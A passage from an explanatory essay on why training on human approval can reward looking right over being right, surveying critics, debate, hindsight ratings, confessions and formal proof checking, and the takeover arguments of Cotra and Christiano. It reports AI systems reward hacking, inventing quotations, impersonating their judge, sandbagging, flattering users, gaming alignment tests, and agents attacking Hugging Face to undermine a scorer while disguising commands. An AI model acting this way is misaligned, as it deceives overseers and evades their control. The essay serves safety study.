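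The same method could test the question more directly, using documents about what human raters approve of and tasks where the raters would be mistaken. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy, but said the team had not explored such uses much.

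## Helping evaluators see the substance

Because a system may learn to do whatever its grader approves of, the grader needs to be hard to fool. Developers can help people as they judge, as OpenAI did by drawing white lines in the robot hand's scene. They can also delay judgement until the consequences appear, reward the system separately for reporting its own faults, or have a computer check the work.

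### More time

The people who judged the reading answers for Wen and colleagues would probably have caught some of the invented quotations if they had been given more than three minutes per question. But careful ratings during training did not prevent the problem. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet training with it raised evaluators' error rate about twice as much as training with the general reward model. Because the task-specific model did not have the story, it could not check any arguments itself and could only learn which ones patient people accept.

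### AI critics

An AI critic reads an output and points out what is wrong with it. Checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching for a fault. In the cinema puzzle, for example, the faulty program passed all five tests the evaluator wrote. A critic could have supplied a queue of customers for which the program failed.

Early experiments with people supported the idea. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in AI-written code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The AI critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether critics will keep up as models improve.

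Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answers. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In three of the five pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones. A single critique provided almost all of this benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

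In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. The judge did less checking with a critic than without one.

People can defer to an AI assistant in a similar way. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts relied too much on an assistant's verdict when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could defeat the purpose of having a human rater. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds that it is difficult to help people judge an AI system they know is usually right. A critic may therefore be more useful if it shows people something they can check, such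 as a failing test or a line from the story, and leaves the verdict to them.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped a false claim would be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent looking for its faults.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not read the passage being debated, because the debaters brought out evidence from it. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Debate apparently helped partly by giving judges evidence, as well as by making them better at weighing arguments.

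Two later studies tested debate on people with strong or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, with OpenAI's GPT-4o arguing both sides. Half the participants were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and the assigned answer was correct about half the time.

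| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser is closer to an ordinary chatbot, and it could mislead people who had started with the right answer. Rahman and colleagues found that when it wrongly contradicted them, they gave up that answer about half the time. Among people with mainstream views, debate was safer, turning a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% with one adviser.

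The gains from debate are still modest. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and with roughly 100 people per condition, the 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Pooling several people's votes after the debate, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Both teams told existing models which side to argue, rather than training them to convince the judges. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to argue consistently for one side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards a shared position. A model that had learned to win approval would probably defend a false answer better. These experiments therefore show that debate can help people resist ordinary persuasion, but they don't test whether it helps against a model that has learned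 to look right instead of being right.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests debate against a policy that is learning to convince its judge, but the judge is a weaker AI model. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

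The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solutions it was attacking. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also point out that a word limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

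*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges another weakness of debate, which is that it assumes the two sides really oppose each other. If two copies of a model did better by supporting the same false account, the judge would hear no objection.

### Judging after the consequences are known

People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. *RLHS* avoids this by collecting the rating only after the rater has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so an AI model simulates the outcomes. In the shopping task, a simulated customer chose a product, learned whether it met the requirement and only then rated the assistant.

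The simulator can work without reading the conversation. The assistant's words still influence what the customer buys, but they cannot change how the purchase turns out. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the assistant cannot use its words to cause them and get a higher reward.

Some invented ratings show how this changes what training rewards. Suppose no product in the shop has the feature a customer needs. An honest assistant says so and gets 3 out of 5. A dishonest one claims that a product has the feature and gets 5 if the customer has not yet discovered the truth, but 1 if the customer has. If the customer discovers the truth before rating with probability q, the dishonest assistant's average rating is:

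5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q

Let q be the chance that the truth comes out before the rating. With immediate ratings, q is 0, and the false claim earns 5 while the honest answer earns 3. If the truth always comes out before the rating, q is 1, and the false claim earns 1 while the honest answer still earns 3. Honesty earns more when q is above one half.

The test with 200 shoppers supports this explanation. For the model trained on hindsight, the average rating hardly changed once buyers learned whether their product was suitable, so their first impression had been fairly accurate. The regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the model trained on immediate ratings. Hindsight training also helped on other tasks. It raised a Llama 3 model's average score on a standard test of invented claims from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings resulted in a score of 0.43.

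Hindsight only helps with errors that evaluators can discover before they give a rating. A product's missing feature is easy to discover, but a flaw in medical advice may take years to cause harm, and the patient may never connect the harm to the advice. Simulating the outcome does not solve this problem if nobody knows enough to do it correctly. The researchers say that longer and more complicated chains of events will need other forms of simulation.

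Hindsight can also expose only some mistakes. In the test with real shoppers, people who bought nothing were told nothing more. If training also gave no feedback on missed purchases, an assistant could wrongly say that nothing in the shop was suitable and never be found out. The booking chatbot avoided exposure in a similar way, by learning to talk users out of booking.

### A separate reward for confessing

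A model may have information about its own faults that no evaluator can see. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting such faults. After answering, the model receives an instruction to write a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it cheated.

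OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

The model could learn to make its confession only look honest, because the reward for confessing also comes from a judge that can make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should still be the easier way to earn this reward. They imagine a programming task so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, which makes tricking the grader the better strategy for the answer. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. If a false denial would fool the confession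 judge half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge often accepted it. The confessions still became more accurate during training, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures. The judge did not have to find a mistake that the confession had already pointed out. Barak and colleagues add that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to report a failure every time.

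This advantage depends on the model knowing what it did wrong and the judge being able to check what it admits. Most failures to confess occurred when the model was confused about the instructions or had not detected its own mistake. A polished error may also go undetected by the model that makes it, as the failed probe on the persuasive reading models suggested. Confessions also follow a fixed form, so they may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

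On one test, the confessions appeared to get worse with training. The test gave models a reason to answer badly on purpose by telling them that a score above 50% would prevent their release. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had deliberately kept its score down. OpenAI has trained models this way only on a small scale, and describes the method as a proof of concept and as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

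### When a computer can check the work

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument without anyone having to find it convincing. Mathematicians write the proof in a programming language called Lean, and the computer verifies each step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct.

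The program that checks the proof would reject a false step, however persuasive it looked to a person. That program could have a bug, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the discovery of such bugs in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. Several independently written programs checked the Riemann proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

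People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, shows how this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

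A proof can be correct but prove a different statement from the one a reader has in mind. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with verified code could easily assume so. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that the new proof proved that exact statement. Human judgement was still necessary, but people had to examine only the statement and its definitions, not 17 million lines of argument.

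Even this smaller task can take a lot of work. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena mentions no one who claims to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. Most work outside mathematics has no formal statement.

### The robot hand, the persuasive answer and the vault

For the robot hand, evaluators needed little more than a better view or an automatic check against the simulator's record. Judging the robot after seeing the consequences would also have worked if it had to lift the object and carry it somewhere, because a hand that only appeared to grasp the object would visibly fail. Debate and confessions would have helped little, since the robot could not explain itself and people could see the mistake once they had the right view.

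A critic is the most natural remedy for the persuasive reading answers, because evaluators mainly needed to know where in the story to look. An automatic check on quotations would also help, although it can't as easily be used to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. A confession might expose invented quotations, but it would probably miss an honest misreading. Hindsight would help only if someone acted on the answer and discovered the mistake, as shoppers do when a product lacks the feature they were promised.

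Most of this help fails in the vault case. A critic could warn that the diamond is a fake, but evaluators would have no way to check the warning, and in a debate the other side could deny it just as convincingly. Later events would not expose a perfect fake either, unless someone eventually found a test that could. Asking the vault's AI to confess is much like asking the reporter whether the diamond is still there. The argument for confessions assumes that verifying a true admission is easier than fooling the judge with a false denial, but with a perfect fake, everything the judge can see supports the denial. A formal proof could show that a plan works in a mathematical model of the vault, but people would still have to know that the model matched the real building. If evaluators can never get evidence of the theft from outside, they are left with looking for it in the predictor's calculations.

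## The argument from these cases to the limits of human feedback

The vault is an extreme case, but people already rate legal arguments, medical advice and programs that they cannot fully check. Many researchers expect this to become normal as AI systems improve, and some of them see a general limit on what human feedback can do. Their argument has five premises:

1. Evaluators judge a system's work from incomplete evidence.
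2. Training rewards the work that evaluators approve.
3. Where approval and truth come apart, training finds the gap.
4. The gap grows as systems take on work that people cannot check.
5. Help for evaluators will not keep pace with the systems they judge.

If all five are true, human feedback alone cannot ensure good behaviour in very capable systems. Someone can accept this and still use RLHF as one safeguard among several. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, takes roughly that position. It separates problems that better practice could solve from those that need a different method. The second group includes people's inability to judge very difficult work and systems' ability to mislead people.

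### Evaluators judge from incomplete evidence

Hardly anyone disputes that the evaluators in these cases lacked relevant evidence. The robot hand's evaluators could not see depth, and the simulated shoppers could not see the product list. It is less clear that missing evidence always matters, because some ratings do not depend on a fact hidden from the raters. Coyne points out that raters sometimes provide evidence about what their own community believes or prefers. If developers want to know whether most people find a joke offensive, a representative group can tell them.

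That objection narrows the argument to work that can be wrong whatever people think of it, which still includes most programming, research and professional advice. Coyne's account of how developers check their raters also helps explain how mistakes survive in such work. Developers compare the raters' verdicts with their own, or measure how often raters agree with each other. If the developers and raters all lack the same evidence, the raters can pass both checks and still be wrong.

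### Training rewards what evaluators approve

This premise comes close to describing RLHF, because a reward model fitted to people's choices learns only from those choices. But human ratings now supply only part of the reward for leading models. When a model is rewarded for passing software tests, the reward doesn't depend on a person's approval.

Replacing the human grader with an automated one doesn't remove the gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a set of hacking tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the vault report who helped investigate, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents already had a way to get the answers by cheating. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them, and most of those that attacked the company were looking for information that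 would help them undermine the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another, which could also mislead a person reading the transcript. The incident suggests that the premise applies to graders in general, but because the agents expected an automated scorer, it is only indirect evidence about human feedback.

A more hopeful objection is that language models already contain a great deal of information about what people want. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, an ability that earlier writers on AI safety had expected to be very hard to achieve. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, made a related point in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while leading alignment work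 at OpenAI. He noted that language models start with detailed information about human preferences and are surprisingly easy to train to behave better. Feedback might then need only to direct a system towards a goal it already represents, which is much easier than defining the goal from nothing.

This is an advantage over Hibbard's recogniser, which had to learn what happiness was from faces and voices. But a system can represent what people want and still do something else. The shopping assistant could apparently draw on the correct product information while telling customers something different, and the later version of o3 usually broke its promise when it had learned that its grader would reward breaking it.

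### Training finds the gap

Cotra (2022) argues for this premise most fully in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of work, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex learns a lot about the world, including how its own training works and how its designers think. Because people make systematic mistakes, deceit sometimes earns a higher rating than honesty, and training pushes Alex to take those opportunities. Cotra calls this playing the training game. Most of the time, this means behaving very well, since people reward that too. She expects that if Magma catches Alex misbehaving and penalises it, Alex will become more patient and harder to catch.

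Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder behaviour that already occurs, "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to look as though it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Its author uses the models in unusual ways and expects such problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with a model on typical programming tasks.

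Quintin Pope's answer in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." Nora Belrose and Pope argue for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Developers can inspect and change every parameter of a neural network, which gives them far more control over it than anyone has over another person. Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a network's secret plot, because the network could use the same capacity to improve its performance.

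The argument is persuasive for plots that do not raise the reward. But an exploit that makes outputs look right without being right does raise the reward, so the same process that would remove a useless plot strengthens the exploit. Developers can also avoid rewarding bad actions only if they can recognise them.

Still, models don't learn to exploit every gap. Zhang's coding model did not exploit lenient tests more as training went on, and the repaired reading model became more accurate. Training can select for an exploit only if the policy already produces it at least occasionally and it gets more reward than the policy's other behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure these selection pressures and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking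 reward. If so, the premise is more likely to hold for models like Alex, which train on almost everything, than for a small model that trains on Python puzzles.

### The gap grows when people cannot check the work

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning will widen an existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. It is harder to learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Police forces could reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and companies could raise profits by manipulating their customers. People would correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated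 for human reasoning. Finding them would then also take trial and error, which would again be directed at something measurable.

Developers could avoid this by refusing to build systems whose plans nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues consider that option in the vault report, but worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build them.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this gradual failure is likely enough to worry about. In the critique's summary, the failure happens only if AI pursues measurable goals well past the point where they track what people want. Christiano himself accepts that in the short term the process would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people would get richer for a time. Societies have lived with bad measures for centuries, so the case for worry depends on AI making them much worse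 or much harder to correct.

Recent measurements also seem to point the other way. Leike, now at Anthropic, describes the company's automated audits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One AI puts a model in a tempting situation, such as running a shopping service on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than its May models, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

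But an audit is also an evaluation, and a model could learn to satisfy it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher predicts that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", because they are getting better at recognising when people are watching.

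Leike has some evidence against this for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed training data that had made the model better at spotting tests, and the resulting model was less aware of tests and less prone to misbehave. If it had behaved well mainly because it recognised tests, one would expect it to misbehave more when it recognised fewer of them. But Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he calls alignment without that ability an unsolved problem.

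### Whether help for evaluators can keep pace

In 2022, Leike's main reason for expecting help to keep up was that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Most people can compare two smartphones although they couldn't build either. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while its reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours on it between them. Even so, separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. (Agreement shows that the reviewers are consistent, which is weaker than showing that they are right.)

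Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether someone else has forged it. Poor food supplements are common because buyers would need a laboratory to test them. In research, a malicious AI could plant a flaw in training code by controlling only the code's random numbers, and a reviewer unfamiliar with the trick would miss it.

Training on reviewers' approval could make such exceptions common. In a discussion of Leike's proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argues that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. One reply is that it is very unclear how large this problem would be. Experience with NeurIPS reviewers offers little guidance, because they judge papers written by people who have not been trained on millions of past reviews.

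Leike's team at OpenAI had tried to measure part of the problem by comparing how well a model recognised flawed answers with how well it pointed out the flaws when asked. A large difference would suggest that the model was withholding something it could detect, as the vault's predictor might. The difference was surprisingly small, and the team struggled to produce a clear one even in tasks they designed for the purpose. Leike found this encouraging, but the difference did not shrink in larger models, which worried him.

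He also thinks the help needs to last only long enough for developers to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. That model could then work on the harder cases, and human researchers could check its work because it would be in their own field. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly proposed using today's well-behaved models to monitor the next generation.

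A plan like this has to work at every handover. For illustration, if each handover had an independent 95% chance of success, ten in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time. The failures might also be connected. A reader of Leike's 2026 article points out that human science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

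*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* emphasises that some kinds of alignment research are easier for people to judge than others. Leike thinks researchers can now measure progress in several areas, including automated audits. But he reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are a matter of judgement, and he counts automated alignment research among them. The premise that help for human judges will fall behind is therefore a forecast, and the modest gains from critics and debate so far neither establish nor refute it.

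### Who has changed position

Christiano's view of the danger has changed mainly in its timing. In 2019, he wanted to replace the image of a sudden AI coup with something slower, although he said fast progress would make the problems worse. In September 2026, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months later, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

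Christiano still describes much the same mechanism as before. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may give the agents goals that correlate with reward but differ from what people want. He now thinks public evidence from recent incidents shows that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

Cotra built her 2022 scenario on assumptions that she chose for clarity and did not necessarily believe. The Hugging Face attack was far more severe than she had expected. She wrote that it felt more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, but she had thought in detail about what a takeover would involve.

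Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about models that deceived people and cheated on tests to write an internal memo about them at Anthropic. By January 2026, he was more optimistic than he had ever been, because fairly simple changes to training had removed much of the misbehaviour. He published this view six months before the Hugging Face attack. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a colleague at Anthropic, is similarly mixed, calling most current models "pretty well aligned" while treating the larger problem as open.

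Leike and Christiano both think that feedback from unaided people will fail once systems do work that people can't understand, but Leike is more optimistic. He expects an AI system that can do research to arrive in time to help, while Christiano fears that progress could become too fast for anyone to respond.

### How the smiley-face stories compare

In both the smiley-face stories and the real cases, a system satisfies a proxy for what people want without producing what they want. The proxy in the stories is a smile, and anyone looking could see that the plan had gone wrong. The failure is easier to miss in RLHF because the proxy is a person's belief about the work.

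The newer failure is much easier to correct once somebody notices it. OpenAI drew white lines for the robot hand, and fresh comparisons stopped the endless rallies in Pong. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew it. But correction can still come late. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces that flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and argues that the model kept contributing to serious harm after the withdrawal. In Yudkowsky's example, nobody could withdraw the AI, because it starts making molecular faces only when it has the power to do so.

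The harms also differ enormously in scale. Systems that exploit people's judgement have produced wrong answers, unsuitable purchases and, in simulations, some dangerous advice. Filling the solar system with smiley faces would require a badly chosen goal and almost unlimited power. The experiments with human feedback are relevant only to how systems acquire bad goals or habits.

These cases may be the old worry in a subtler form, or they may be an engineering fault. The history gives the first reading some support, because Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that earns its reward when people press a button, which is closer to RLHF than smiling is. He has not softened his view since. His 2025 book with Soares argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts the year's escapes and attacks by AI agents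 and considers how well that book has aged.

The engineering reading fits the best-documented cases better. The robot hand's pose had a specific cause and a simple remedy, as did much of the failure in the disputed reading experiment. Other faults are in the method itself. In the software installation example, ordinary RLHF cannot produce the best policy at any level of evaluator trust when the chance of success is low. Even there, a second source of evidence could help.

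Each of these repairs depended on somebody who could see more than the original evaluators. Hibbard's 2004 defence had the same requirement, since people can object to a strange new kind of smile only if they can tell that it is strange. The old worry still applies to faults that nobody is able to notice. The vault example describes such a fault, but no experiment has yet shown ordinary training producing one, and it is hard to see how an experiment could do so without enabling the researchers to notice the fault.

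### An incentive, a common failure or a catastrophe

The conclusions people draw from these cases vary widely in strength. The weakest is that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead evaluators. This nearly follows from the fact that evaluators have incomplete evidence and the reward depends on their approval, and even the critics of the reading experiment accept it.

A stronger conclusion is that current training often makes models act on this incentive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, for example by writing programs that contain the answers to known tests or by playing down problems in their work. Playing down problems comes close to looking right instead of being right. But much of this evidence concerns automated scores, and Leike's audits suggest that developers can reduce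 misbehaviour quickly when they can measure it. We do not know how often ordinary human feedback makes a model better at misleading people, because the main experiment on that question gave its reading model too little text.

The strongest conclusion, that training on approval leads to catastrophe, needs several more premises:

- AI systems become powerful enough to cause harm that people cannot reverse.
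- Their pursuit of reward or approval becomes a lasting aim, such as gaining influence, or else society hands so many decisions to them that flawed measures do the damage.
- Developers keep training stronger systems in much the same way despite warning signs.
- Monitoring, limits on access and other safeguards fail when people need them.

The evidence that models make polished errors does not show that they have lasting aims, and a persuasive style alone gives a model no reason to resist control. Christiano's 2019 account of influence-seeking explains how training could produce a model with such an aim. A system that seeks influence would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. He says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes this outcome more likely. But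 training changes systems gradually, and it might make them behave roughly as intended before they are sophisticated enough to scheme.

His slower scenario does not need a scheming system. People would keep improving profits, reported safety and apparent prosperity while losing the ability to tell whether life was getting better, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. This scenario follows more directly from the evidence about approval, but it requires errors of judgement to accumulate uncorrected across a whole society.

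Current AI systems may not yet be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They based the review solely on Anthropic's own report. Their main reason may not hold for long if Christiano is right that, without a slowdown, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

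The premises about how people respond are the most open to change. Cotra's 2022 argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. In her *Appendices* to that article, she expects an eventual takeover even if developers test for bad behaviour and retrain models to remove it, unless they become worried enough to switch to another strategy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.
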